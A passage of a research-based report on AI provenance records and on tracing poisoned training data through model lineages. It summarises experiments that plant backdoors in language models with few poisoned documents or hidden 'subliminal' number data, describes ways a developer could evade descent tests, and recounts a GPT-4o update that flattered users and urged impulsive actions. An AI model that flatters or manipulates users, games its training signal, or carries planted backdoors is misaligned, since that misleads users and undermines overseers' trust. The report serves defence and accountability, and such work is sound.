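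California's law on training data, AB 2013, wouldn't necessarily reveal such a link. According to Hong and colleagues, it requires developers to disclose whether they used synthetic data but not exactly where that data came from. The researchers want disclosure rules to cover these earlier sources, but acknowledge that companies may resist by calling them trade secrets.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee openness about its data. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores companies out of 100, the open-model developers IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which also release open models, averaged 30. IBM alone scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. These scores cover many subjects besides training data, so they are only a rough guide to how well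 a company documents lineage.

Meta's and Alibaba's low scores matter particularly for tracing because so many developers build on their models. In Adhikesaven and colleagues' data, Alibaba's Qwen family had directly shaped 167 later models and datasets, and Meta's Llama family 157.

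## What poisoning experiments show about tracing a bad dataset

Poisoning experiments can help show whether complete records would lead an investigator to a poisoned dataset, because the researchers know which data they planted. Repository surveys can't show this, though they do show how often the link between a model and its training data is missing.

### How little poisoned data is enough

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch. Larger models normally get more training text, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each model's training text to make the model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

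The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.00016%. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models harder to poison. Fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave a similar result. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, and the number of poisoned examples mattered much more.

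A dataset's share of the training data is therefore a poor guide to whether a record can leave it out. The EU template sets a 3% threshold for naming a public dataset. If all of the largest model's training text were public, that threshold would be 7.8 billion tokens, over 18,000 times the amount of poison Souly and colleagues used.

Gibberish is easy to plant and measure, and a more complicated behaviour might need more documents, but false medical advice also seems to need very little data. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a notice from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes how Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack by planting medical misinformation in a popular training dataset. The resulting models could have endangered patients. NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, reports that they corrupted only 0.001%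 of the data and that standard benchmarks did not detect the damage.

### Four tasks for an investigator

"Tracing a poisoned dataset" can mean several tasks, and a bill of materials is much more useful for some than for others.

| Task | What a bill of materials contributes |
|---|---|
| Detect that a model is poisoned | Almost nothing |
| Find the dataset responsible | A short list of suspects, if several models have good records |
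| Find the bad documents in that dataset | The exact version to search |
| Find every affected descendant | A list of exposed models, which still need testing |

Detecting poisoned data depends on how the model behaves, and ordinary tests are a weak check. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o fine-tuned on poisoned medical data scored much like clean versions on medical benchmarks. A backdoor is even harder to notice unless a test includes its trigger. Harmful data can also pass safety screening, as Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Follow the Gradient*.

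A complete bill of materials wouldn't have flagged any of these models, just as an accurate SBOM wouldn't have flagged the Contec monitor. Records become useful once one model has misbehaved, because they show which other models to test in the same way.

### Narrowing the suspects with several models

Suppose hospitals use five models from different developers, and three of the models have begun to recommend dangerous doses of a painkiller. Their bills of materials list these datasets. (The names are fictitious.)

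| | WardNotes | ClinicChat | PillFacts | LabTables | CareForum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, misbehaving | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Model 2, misbehaving | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Model 3, misbehaving | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Model 4, sound | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Model 5, sound | no | yes | no | yes | no |

If D₁ is the set of datasets listed for Model 1, and so on, the investigator keeps what the misbehaving models share and removes anything that a sound model also used:

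suspects = (D₁ ∩ D₂ ∩ D₃) − (D₄ ∪ D₅)

The three misbehaving models were all trained on WardNotes, ClinicChat and PillFacts. Model 4 was trained on WardNotes and Model 5 on ClinicChat, and neither misbehaved, so the investigator can identify PillFacts as the only suspect without opening a dataset.

Now suppose that Model 2's developer forgot to list PillFacts. The three records then share only WardNotes and ClinicChat, and both are ruled out because sound models used them too. No suspect is left, so the investigator can at least tell that something is wrong. If Model 5's record also omits ClinicChat, ClinicChat becomes the only suspect, although it is harmless, and the investigator sees no sign of a mistake.

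Gaps like these are normal. Erfan and colleagues found a dataset listed in only 39.35% of the records they generated for fairly popular models. If each of the three misbehaving models independently had a 39.35% chance of listing PillFacts, the chance that all three listed it would be about 6%.

A more forgiving method would rank each dataset by the share of misbehaving models that used it minus the share of sound models that did. With PillFacts missing from Model 2's record, PillFacts would still correctly rank first, with a score of 2/3 − 0 ≈ 0.67, while WardNotes and ClinicChat would each score 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. With the second omission, however, ClinicChat's score would rise to 1, and the method would wrongly rank it first.

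The labels in the first column can be wrong too. Model 4 might have a backdoor that no tester has triggered, or its developer might have trained it on a sample of a poisoned dataset that was too small to have an effect. If PillFacts contained 250 poisoned documents and a developer used a random 40% of it, the training data would include about 100 of them, the number that failed in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The model would look sound, and investigators would wrongly rule out PillFacts. A useful record would therefore state how much of each dataset the developer used.

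Broad entries cause a similar error. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies whether text injected into web pages survives crawling and filtering and ends up in training data. It reports that most documents in a modern training collection come from huge, varied web crawls, and only 0.067% come from Wikipedia, a common subject of earlier poisoning research. If all five models listed only "web crawl", an investigator would rule it out because some of those models were sound, even if a crawl from March contained poison that a crawl from January did not. The entry needs at least the crawl's date and the filter version.

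### When two datasets cause the harm together

The calculation assumed that a single dataset caused the harm. WardNotes and ClinicChat together explain the results in the table as well as PillFacts does, because all three misbehaving models used both, while each sound model used only one of them. If the harm requires both datasets, the method rules out each one separately and incorrectly identifies PillFacts as the cause.

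Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed in *Homeopathic Learning* that a dataset with no visible effect on its own can change a model's behaviour when mixed with other data. They told a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, then had it write lists of numbers for prompts that mentioned a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 ordinary lists, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never on the control prompts.

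The extra training time doesn't explain this. Training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, and using twenty times as many produced it at most 4.0% of the time.

The researchers' explanation is that the number task and the name Michael always appear together in the poisoned lists, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. It mostly attributes German to the task, which has no visible effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the task without the trait, leaving the name as the better explanation. They express this with a simple regression model:

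L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q·n))

L is the fraction of the trait that appears when someone uses the trigger, p and n are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constant a represents the model's resistance to linking the trait with the task, and c represents its resistance to linking the trait with the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 0.03 without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 0.76, but adding the same number of unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03.

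Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on archaic bird names, again with Michael as the trigger, adding modern bird names raised the share of answers in a 19th-century voice from 8.1% to 71.9%. In a small image classifier, adding clean images raised the rate of planted errors from 9.8% to 60.5%. The most worrying result came from training on examples of a model gaming its tasks under a special instruction. Adding clean examples raised the share of misaligned answers under that instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%, while the share under an ordinary instruction stayed close to the untrained model's.

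These experiments show that two datasets can interact, but not how often they do in practice. The researchers constructed the poison themselves, and they tested fine-tuning, not pretraining, on two small language models. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the amount of clean data made little difference. Looking for a single bad dataset is still a sensible first step.

An investigator who suspects an interaction could train one small model on PillFacts and another on WardNotes and ClinicChat together. Testing every pair of datasets would take many training runs, because 50 shared datasets form 1,225 pairs. The effect can also depend on the proportions of the data. When Clarke and colleagues kept the training set at 30,000 examples, the German backdoor was strongest, at 58.7%, with 30% poisoned data, and absent when the data was all clean or all poisoned. An investigator couldn't repeat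 the training mix from a bill of materials that named both datasets but not their amounts.

### Data that another model wrote

The German experiment builds on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered and named. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything other than numbers, then fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student becomes more likely to choose a cat when asked for its favourite animal. According to Clarke and colleagues, later work has passed on backdoors in this way too.

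A person reading the numbers would find nothing about cats, so the dataset's record has to include at least the name, version and hash of the model that generated them. Those details may not be enough to distinguish a poisoned dataset from a clean one. In the German experiment, Qwen3-8B generated both the poisoned and the clean lists, but from different instructions. A dataset bill of materials should therefore record the instructions as well.

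The lineage of both models also matters, because Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher passes hidden traits to a student only if they share a starting model. Suppose TriageDesk's supplier uses a descendant of Heron-Chat to write practice triage notes, then fine-tunes Heron-Chat on them. The descendant could pass a hidden trait to Heron-Chat. If the notes came from an unrelated model family, they probably wouldn't pass on hidden traits, but Heron-Chat could still learn false statements written in plain language, as an early version of Claude 4 did from Claude 3's text.

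Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues consider it a fragile side effect of low-rank adapters. In their tests, it weakened when the adapter was too small or too large, and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. The effect also depended on the instructions given at test time. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the instruction used in training, but in only 12.9% with no instruction, compared with a baseline of 8.9%.

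Clarke and colleagues found the German trait in a second model, Gemma, at every adapter size they tried. They also found it with full fine-tuning, although in most of those runs it vanished later in training. The effect therefore seems too unreliable to assume that every student model inherits its teacher's traits. Testers may also miss the trait if their instructions differ from those used in training.

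### Why a matching hash doesn't mean safe data

In the German experiment, training on the same 5,000 lists produced a harmless model when used alone and a backdoored one when mixed with other data. A file containing those lists would have had the same hash in both cases, so the hash alone could not have shown whether training on the file would produce a backdoor.

Timing matters too. A hash exposes bad documents that someone adds after the publisher has computed it, but not documents that were already there.

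*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a bill of materials with signed hashes for datasets, training code and weights. Comparing the hashes can reveal tampering after signing. It can also reveal that two developers used the same file, which the intersection method needs to establish. The paper acknowledges that "trusted" doesn't necessarily mean "secure". Showing that a developer trained on the file with that hash is a separate problem.

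### Finding the bad documents

Once the records point to PillFacts, the investigator still has to find perhaps 250 bad documents in it. Training data attribution can help by estimating which training examples shaped a particular output. The most direct method would be to remove one example, retrain the model and see what changes, but nobody can afford to do that for millions of examples. Influence functions approximate the result:

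influence of z on z′ = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

z is a training example and z′ is the suspicious output. Each ∇L is a gradient, which describes how the model's error on that text changes as its weights change. H describes the curvature of the training error around the final weights. A high score means that training on z probably changed the weights in a way that made z′ more likely.

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) tested this by training small models with and without the sentences that taught a particular grammatical pattern or fact. High-scoring examples were relevant on average but didn't always contain the pattern or fact itself. The paper also cites a study of models with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact reached the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

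Training documents are harder to trace when many of them repeat the same content. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model on invented facts and tried to recover the documents each fact came from. One established method, TRAK, found about 90% of them when each fact appeared in a single document, but under 10% when it appeared in 50. This is discouraging because a poisoner is likely to repeat the same message many times.

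Much of the loss came from averaging scores over whole documents when only a few words mattered. Scoring only the most relevant words, and changing the error measure used to compute the gradients, raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. An ordinary word search also did well because the invented facts used distinctive terms.

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and asked the models about the articles. They made word matching less useful by rephrasing the questions and adding decoy documents. Their best method placed a correct source among its top ten suggestions 52.2% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the best text search.

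Speed is becoming less of an obstacle. Reddy and colleagues scored 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight processors. They also tested whether the scores could separate insecure code, which can make a model trained on it misbehave on tasks far removed from programming, from closely matched secure code. Chance would rank a randomly chosen insecure example above a secure one 50% of the time. The scores did so 86.5% of the time for one model but only 60.4% for another.

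Even a method that scored much better would produce many false alarms. Suppose a method catches 90% of poisoned examples and flags 5% of clean ones. In a dataset of a million examples with 250 poisoned, it would flag 225 poisoned examples and about 50,000 clean ones.

The best results come from a narrower problem. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, planted backdoors in code-completion models, usually with 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. Their system, CodeTracer, starts from a bad completion a user reported. A language model describes the unsafe behaviour, a search picks the 500 most similar training files, and the language model judges each one.

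CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files across eight kinds of attack. In one test it flagged about 60 files, 40 of them clean, but a person could check that many in a day. It works because the poisoned files contain the same unsafe logic as the reported code, so it would have nothing to match in the German number lists.

Attribution is also harder when datasets interact, because most methods score examples one at a time. In the German experiment, removing the clean lists would have removed the backdoor, so a method might reasonably score them as influential. Different methods can also give different results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. For example, a developer under suspicion might report only the results that clear its dataset.

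CodeTracer needs the fine-tuning files themselves, and the other methods need the training examples they score. If PillFacts has changed since training and nobody kept the old version, attribution may search data that the model was not trained on. A bill of materials can identify the right version, but the developer or publisher must also have kept a copy.

### Finding the descendants

An investigator who has found the bad dataset can search the records for everything derived from it, as in the CarePages example. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) pointed out that a provenance graph can be followed in either direction. The search has to include links through generated data as well as weights, or it would miss a student model trained on a poisoned teacher model's answers.

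Attribution can't replace the records because it searches the training data of a model already under suspicion. Testing every model for the same bad behaviour would work only if the investigator knew the trigger and had access to all the models.

The search finds exposed models, some of which may be harmless. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they mixed in the poison. They didn't test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic safety training, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. One study found that a gibberish backdoor survived two kinds of later training. Another found that backdoors persisted more often in larger models, but its researchers hadn't planted them during pretraining.

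TriageModel is several steps removed from CarePages v3, so its supplier would have to test it before concluding that it was affected. A negative result would be convincing only if the supplier had tested the right trigger.

It is unclear whether anyone has traced a real poisoning attack through provenance records. All the experiments above took place in laboratories, and their tracing methods searched training data, not bills of materials from several developers. Radanliev and colleagues designed an evaluation for their AI bill of materials that covered completeness, known software flaws, reproducibility and running costs, but not poisoning. Anthropic traced Claude 4's false statements to text from Claude 3, but that contamination was accidental, and the company could search its own training data. A hospital or downstream developer would have to rely on what the model's developer had recorded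 and was willing to share.

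## Whether provenance records can be verified

A hospital that receives a model's record from the developer has to decide how far to believe it. Suppose the record for Heron-Chat 1 names Heron-Base 1 as its parent and ChatPairs v2 as its training data. The hospital would want to know whether the record has three properties:

- It is unaltered if nobody has changed it since its author finished it.
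- It is true if the developer really did train Heron-Chat on ChatPairs v2, starting from Heron-Base 1.
- It is complete if the developer used no other dataset or parent model.

A digital signature can show that a provenance record hasn't changed since it was signed, but not that the record is true. The same applies to a signed software bill of materials (SBOM). To sign a record, its author combines the record's hash with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that record. This check also succeeds when a developer has signed a record containing false information.

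### How an observer makes a signed record

One remedy is for someone other than the developer to write the record. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype platform that trains the model itself, records what it did and signs the result. The attestation in the table uses in-toto, a framework for signed records of each step in making software.

| Step | What happens | Whom a checker has to trust |
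|---|---|---|
| Upload | The developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and settings | The developer, for where the files came from |
| Training | The platform runs an approved program in an isolated container and logs the settings, software and results | The platform, and the makers of the software it runs |
| Hashing | The platform hashes the inputs, the trained model and the logs | The platform |
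| Attestation | The platform lists the hashes in a signed attestation that ties the inputs to the outputs | Whoever holds the private key |
| Record | The platform writes a CycloneDX bill of materials that refers to the attestation, and signs that too | Whoever holds the private key |
| Checking | The hospital checks both signatures and hashes its own copy of the model | Whoever supplied the public key |

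Suppose TriageDesk's supplier used a platform like this to train its medical adapter on TriageNotes v4. If someone later swapped the adapter, the new adapter's hash would not match the record. If the supplier edited the record, the signature check would fail.

The supplier could still cheat by fine-tuning Heron-Chat on an undeclared dataset before uploading it as the starting point. The platform would correctly record the altered model's hash, and a checker would notice the substitution only by comparing the recorded hash with one published by Heron's developer. Vandendriessche and colleagues leave automatically linking records into a full lineage for future work.

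Developers also can't run their own code on the platform, because that code could bypass the logging. Large AI developers write their own training software, so they could hardly use such a platform as it stands. An alternative is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement of which program it ran. This could allow custom code, but it ties developers to particular hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to leak data from such environments. Anyone checking the records would also have to trust the chip maker.

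### What the prototypes tested

AIBoMGen took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average to make the record. This added about 3% to the time of the shortest training jobs, which took 13 seconds, and 0.2% to that of the longest, which took 231 seconds. These were small jobs on a computer with one consumer graphics card, and the platform handles only classification and regression on images or tables.

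If one processor core hashes a gigabyte a second, it would take about 12 days to hash a petabyte, but a thousand cores could finish in under 20 minutes. Hashing time therefore seems a smaller obstacle for large developers than the ban on custom code.

The evidence for the platform's security is weaker than its timing measurements. Vandendriessche and colleagues report that the platform reliably detects changed files, but they mostly reason about types of attack instead of measuring how often each succeeds. They concede that an attacker who escaped the container or stole the signing key could defeat the system. A well-formed but poisoned dataset would pass, because the platform doesn't evaluate the data's content.

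TAIBOM, the signed bill of materials from Safronov and colleagues, can link records made on different platforms. A data provider signs a dataset's hash, version and licence. The record of the training run refers to that signed entry and to the training code, the record of the weights refers to the training run, and the record of the deployed system refers to the weights. A hospital can follow these references back through organisations that share no computers, but it has to trust each signer's account of its own stage, as well as the system that issues the keys.

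Safronov and colleagues compare the features of TAIBOM with those of SPDX, CycloneDX and model cards, but report no attack tests, running times or model sizes. They credit TAIBOM with detecting data poisoning, but its hashes can reveal only poisoning that occurs after signing.

One proposal for very large datasets is to sign hashes of a sample of the data. If an attacker altered 250 of a million blocks and the sample covered a random 1%, the chance of catching at least one altered block would be 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 92%. That holds only if the attacker can't find out which blocks are in the sample. If the signed record lists them, the attacker can alter only blocks outside the sample.

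Radanliev and colleagues tested a record by repeating the work it described. They simulated a trusted research environment, a secure setting for analysing sensitive data, and used it to run a model that predicts cancer outcomes. Their software tied hashes of the results to the model's record, and they report 98.7% fidelity when reproducing the work. The main test used a decision-tree method, which takes much less computation to rerun than the training of a large language model.

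### Model signing in practice

Tools for signing models are available, including one that the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released in 2025. It builds on Sigstore, a free service for signing software. Sigstore's public log, Rekor, makes it harder to backdate a signature or issue one secretly. There seems to be no published count of how many public models are signed or how many users check a signature before loading a model.

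The prototypes are still some way from routine use. AIBoMGen signs everything with a single key pair, so anyone who stole the private key could forge records for every customer. Vandendriessche and colleagues propose separate keys for each organisation, held in secure hardware, and list Sigstore and Rekor as future work.

How to withdraw a signature is also an unsolved problem. If researchers found poisoned data in PillFacts, its provider's signature would still verify, and so would the signatures on every model trained on it. Safronov and colleagues want something like the system for revoking website certificates, but they have not yet designed it.

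### Proof of training data

Other methods test the developer's account against the model itself. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets out the problem of proving to an outside verifier which data produced a model. The developer hands over a transcript containing the data, the code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Repeating the whole run would take too much computation, and the weights would never match exactly because of small differences between computers. The verifier instead makes checks that need less computation.

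The first stops a developer from inventing a dataset to fit a finished model. Training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. The developer has to compute the seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the training examples, and r is a number the developer picks. Changing one letter of one example changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the data.

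The second check relies on memorisation. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, then gradually forgets. The verifier measures this as

M = average error on unseen text − error on the claimed example

M should peak at the first checkpoint after the example appears in the transcript. If it doesn't, the developer may have faked the checkpoint or skipped the data. The verifier also looks for suspicious jumps in the weights between checkpoints, and can rerun the training between those checkpoints.

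Choi and colleagues tried these checks on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, and the memorisation test on models with up to a billion. The checks exposed a transcript that combined two training runs, and another with made-up checkpoints added. The new tests would add about 1.3% to the cost of training, not counting any repeated training.

Undeclared data was harder to catch. The verifier can't test for memorisation of text it has never seen, so it has to notice a jump in the weights and retrain. In the smallest such attack, the undeclared data equalled 5% of one of 18 segments, or about 0.3% of the whole run. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in their largest model with a share of the training data about 1,700 times smaller. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss small additions and inserted backdoors. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning,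 in which the model generates training data as it goes.

Later work gets useful evidence from the finished model alone. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that a finished model predicts text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training. They sample n training examples and compute the rank correlation ρ between the examples' positions in the training order and the probabilities the tested model assigns them. If the developer shuffled the data and the tested model has no connection with that training run, any correlation is due to chance.

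The correlation is tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. The strength of the evidence is roughly

t ≈ ρ√n

With ρ = 0.01, increasing the number of examples from 10,000 to a million raises t from 1, which often occurs by chance, to 10, which essentially never does.

This test found a record that appears to be false. According to its documentation, Pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model that researchers often use to study training, was trained on a version of a dataset with the duplicates removed. But the model's predictions followed the order of the version with duplicates, and the probability of such a strong match by chance is about 10⁻⁶⁰. The error was probably an honest mistake, and a signature on the documentation would still have verified as valid.

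### Testing descent from the weights

If both models' weights are available, a checker can test whether one was derived from the other, as claimed, without any records. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of the hidden units, the small computing elements inside each layer. The random starting weights determine this order, and fine-tuning normally does not change it.

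The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, allowing each unit only one partner. It then measures whether the partners sit in the same positions:

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and d is the difference in position between partners. In a layer with five units, pairing units 1 to 5 with units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4 gives Σd² = 2 and r = 0.9, which suggests a common origin. Pairing them with 3, 5, 1, 2 and 4 gives Σd² = 22 and r = −0.1, about what unrelated models would give. Real layers have thousands of units, and the test combines the results from all layers.

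Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models in 210 pairs and identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models was descended from Meta's Llama 2 and had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2 itself. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Llama 2.

A cheat can defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units, which doesn't change the model's answers, so Zhu and colleagues devised a second test. It pairs the two models' units twice, each time using a different set of values, and checks whether the pairings agree. A cheat would have to shuffle both sets in the same way. The test still worked after they retrained single layers from scratch. It also found which layers of a Llama model Meta had kept when making a smaller one, and could detect parts that one model had taken from another.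 Merging fine-tuned copies of the same model by averaging them should leave the units in order, so a checker could probably still detect the common ancestor.

The tests can show that two models are related, but not whether one was derived from the other or both came from a third. If TriageModel and LetterWriter's model both came from Heron-Chat, for example, neither test could rule out that one was derived from the other.

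Distillation is a bigger gap because a student model that starts from its own random weights counts as independent, even if it learned everything from the teacher's answers. Hidden traits pass from teacher to student only if both started from the same model, which the tests could still reveal. But a student can learn plainly written false advice from any teacher.

### Testing descent from the answers

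A hospital that rents a model over the internet can see its answers but can't inspect its weights. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena test whether one model was derived from another by giving both the same prompts and counting how often they produce the same next word or piece of a word. Unrelated models often produce the same output too, so the test checks whether a model matches its suspected parent significantly more often than it matches any of a set of unrelated control models.

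Suppose a model matches its suspected parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 540. A standard test for comparing two proportions gives

z = (0.62 − 0.54) / √(2 × 0.58 × 0.42 / 1,000) ≈ 3.6

This is strong evidence of descent. If further training reduced the number of matches with the parent to 560, z would fall to about 0.9 and the test would not detect the descent.

Nikolić and colleagues tested for related pairs among more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights. Their test found 80% to 90% of the related pairs, and 90% to 95% of the pairs it flagged as related were. However, Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a parent model and its descendant, so two medical models from different companies might look related even if they are not.

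*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses 40 multiple-choice questions to reduce such false matches, chosen because the source model consistently gets them wrong in an unusual way. The measure is how often the suspect model gives the same wrong answer. Shared odd mistakes suggest that one model derives from the other, much as they suggest copying in two exam papers.

In a test of 770 pairs from 56 models, the method detected 87.8% of related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones. The related models included fine-tuned, merged, quantised and distilled versions, but the overall rate doesn't show how well the method handles each kind. Four earlier methods, including the one from Nikolić and colleagues, detected at most 19.4%. They did much worse when the two models received prompts in different formats, whereas the best reached 81.6% when the formats matched. Nobody tried to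 evade the test, which a provider could do by changing the model's answers to likely questions.

A false alarm rate of 1% is still high for a search through a large repository. If 20 of 10,000 models descend from a poisoned one, the test would find about 18 of them and wrongly flag about 100 others. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their scores as the only basis for an accusation, but an investigator could reasonably use them to decide which developers to ask for records first.

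The training-order test can also detect whether one model was derived from another. For all but six of over 40 fine-tuned models, including some made by averaging, the probability of the result arising by chance was below one in 100 million. The clearest failures were small models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test still worked on a model that had been trained on 2.3 trillion more tokens, but it needed far more queries. It would probably miss a distilled student, because the student was never trained on the teacher's data in the same order.

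| Test | What the tester needs | Result | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Both models' weights | All 69 related pairs found among 210 | Still worked after 750 billion tokens |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | The source's training order, and queries to the suspect | Strong evidence for all but six of over 40 models | Needs more queries |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Queries to both models and to controls | 80% to 90% of related pairs found | Heavy training can hide the link |
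| Zhang and colleagues | The source's scores for each option, and the suspect's answers | 87.8% found, with 1% false alarms | No separate rate for heavy training |

### Which checks secure which property

| Check | Unaltered | True | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's signature | Yes, from the time of signing | No | No |
| Observed training | Yes | Yes for that run, if the platform is honest | For that run's inputs, but not their history |
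| Proof of training data | Only if the verifier also checks a signature or hash | Largely | Catches large omissions only |
| Test of descent | No | Can support or contradict a named parent | Can reveal a missing parent if the tester thinks to try it |

Completeness is the hardest property of a provenance record to verify, because a verifier has to rule out undeclared datasets and models. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a developer that trains first on privately scraped data and then on the declared data. Everything the developer says about the second stage could be true, but the record would still be incomplete. To rule out an earlier stage, a verifier would have to trace the checkpoints back to the random starting weights.

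Tests of descent could help with the many models on Hugging Face that have no listed parent. A checker could compare such a model with a few dozen popular base models and fill in a likely ancestor. There is no similar way to fill in an unlisted dataset, because the training-order test works only if the tester already has the dataset and knows its training order.

### Trade secrets and personal data

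The stronger checks require information that developers want to keep secret. Choi and colleagues' verifier, for example, receives the data, the code and the weights. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* points out that encryption alone doesn't solve this, because a verifier has to decrypt the weights to test them. A confidential file at a regulator, like FDA's proposed master files, would keep the information from competitors, but the regulator would still have to test whether it was true.

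A developer could reveal less by filing a hashed commitment. Before training, Heron's developer would hash all its documents and give the regulator only the result. If a dispute arose two years later, the developer would have to produce documents that matched the hash, so it couldn't quietly drop CarePages from the list. The commitment doesn't prove that the developer trained on those documents. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could disclose only hashes at first, then supply the data and weights on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. The verifier would run the tests there.

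A hash tree lets a developer commit to a collection of documents and later prove that one of them was included without revealing the others. The developer hashes each document, then hashes the hashes in pairs until one remains, and files that last hash. To prove that a document was in a collection of a million, the developer reveals it and about 20 hashes. An ordinary hash tree can't prove that a document was absent, which is what a developer suspected of using it would most want to show.

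Kuditipudi and colleagues propose another form of partial disclosure. A developer could publish the training order of only its Wikipedia documents, which are already public, and outsiders could use that order to test whether other models descend from the developer's model. The rest of the training data would remain undisclosed and unverified.

Hashing may not protect personal data that is easy to guess. If a triage note contains little more than a name, a date and a common complaint, someone could hash likely combinations until one matched. Adding a secret random value to each note before hashing prevents this, but two suppliers holding the same note would then get different hashes, so an investigator could no longer find shared notes by comparing the suppliers' hashes.

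If the hospital has to erase a patient's note, the supplier can no longer repeat the original training run exactly. With a hash tree, the supplier can at least keep the erased note's hash and prove that the remaining notes are the ones it committed to.

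## What incidents in deployed AI services show about recording changes

Tests of descent compare models, but a deployed service can change while its model stays the same. The best evidence of how such changes go wrong is developers' own accounts of incidents, which resemble case reports in medicine.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, that made it flatter users, feed their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished it the next day. By Sunday, usage data and user feedback had made the problem clear. Staff changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

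The update changed GPT-4o's weights. OpenAI had retrained the model with several adjustments, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal scores a model's answers during training, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each adjustment had looked beneficial by itself. However, users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the adjustments together weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

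OpenAI noticed the behaviour within two days and published a tentative explanation a week after the rollout. A model bill of materials could have shown that the weights had a new hash and that user ratings were a new source of training data, but not that the combination was harmful.

The test results wouldn't have shown the model's flattery, because OpenAI had no test for it in its release process. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company decided to launch anyway because of the positive signals from users. An investigator would probably have learned more from a record of that decision than from any list of components.

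### xAI's changes to Grok's instructions

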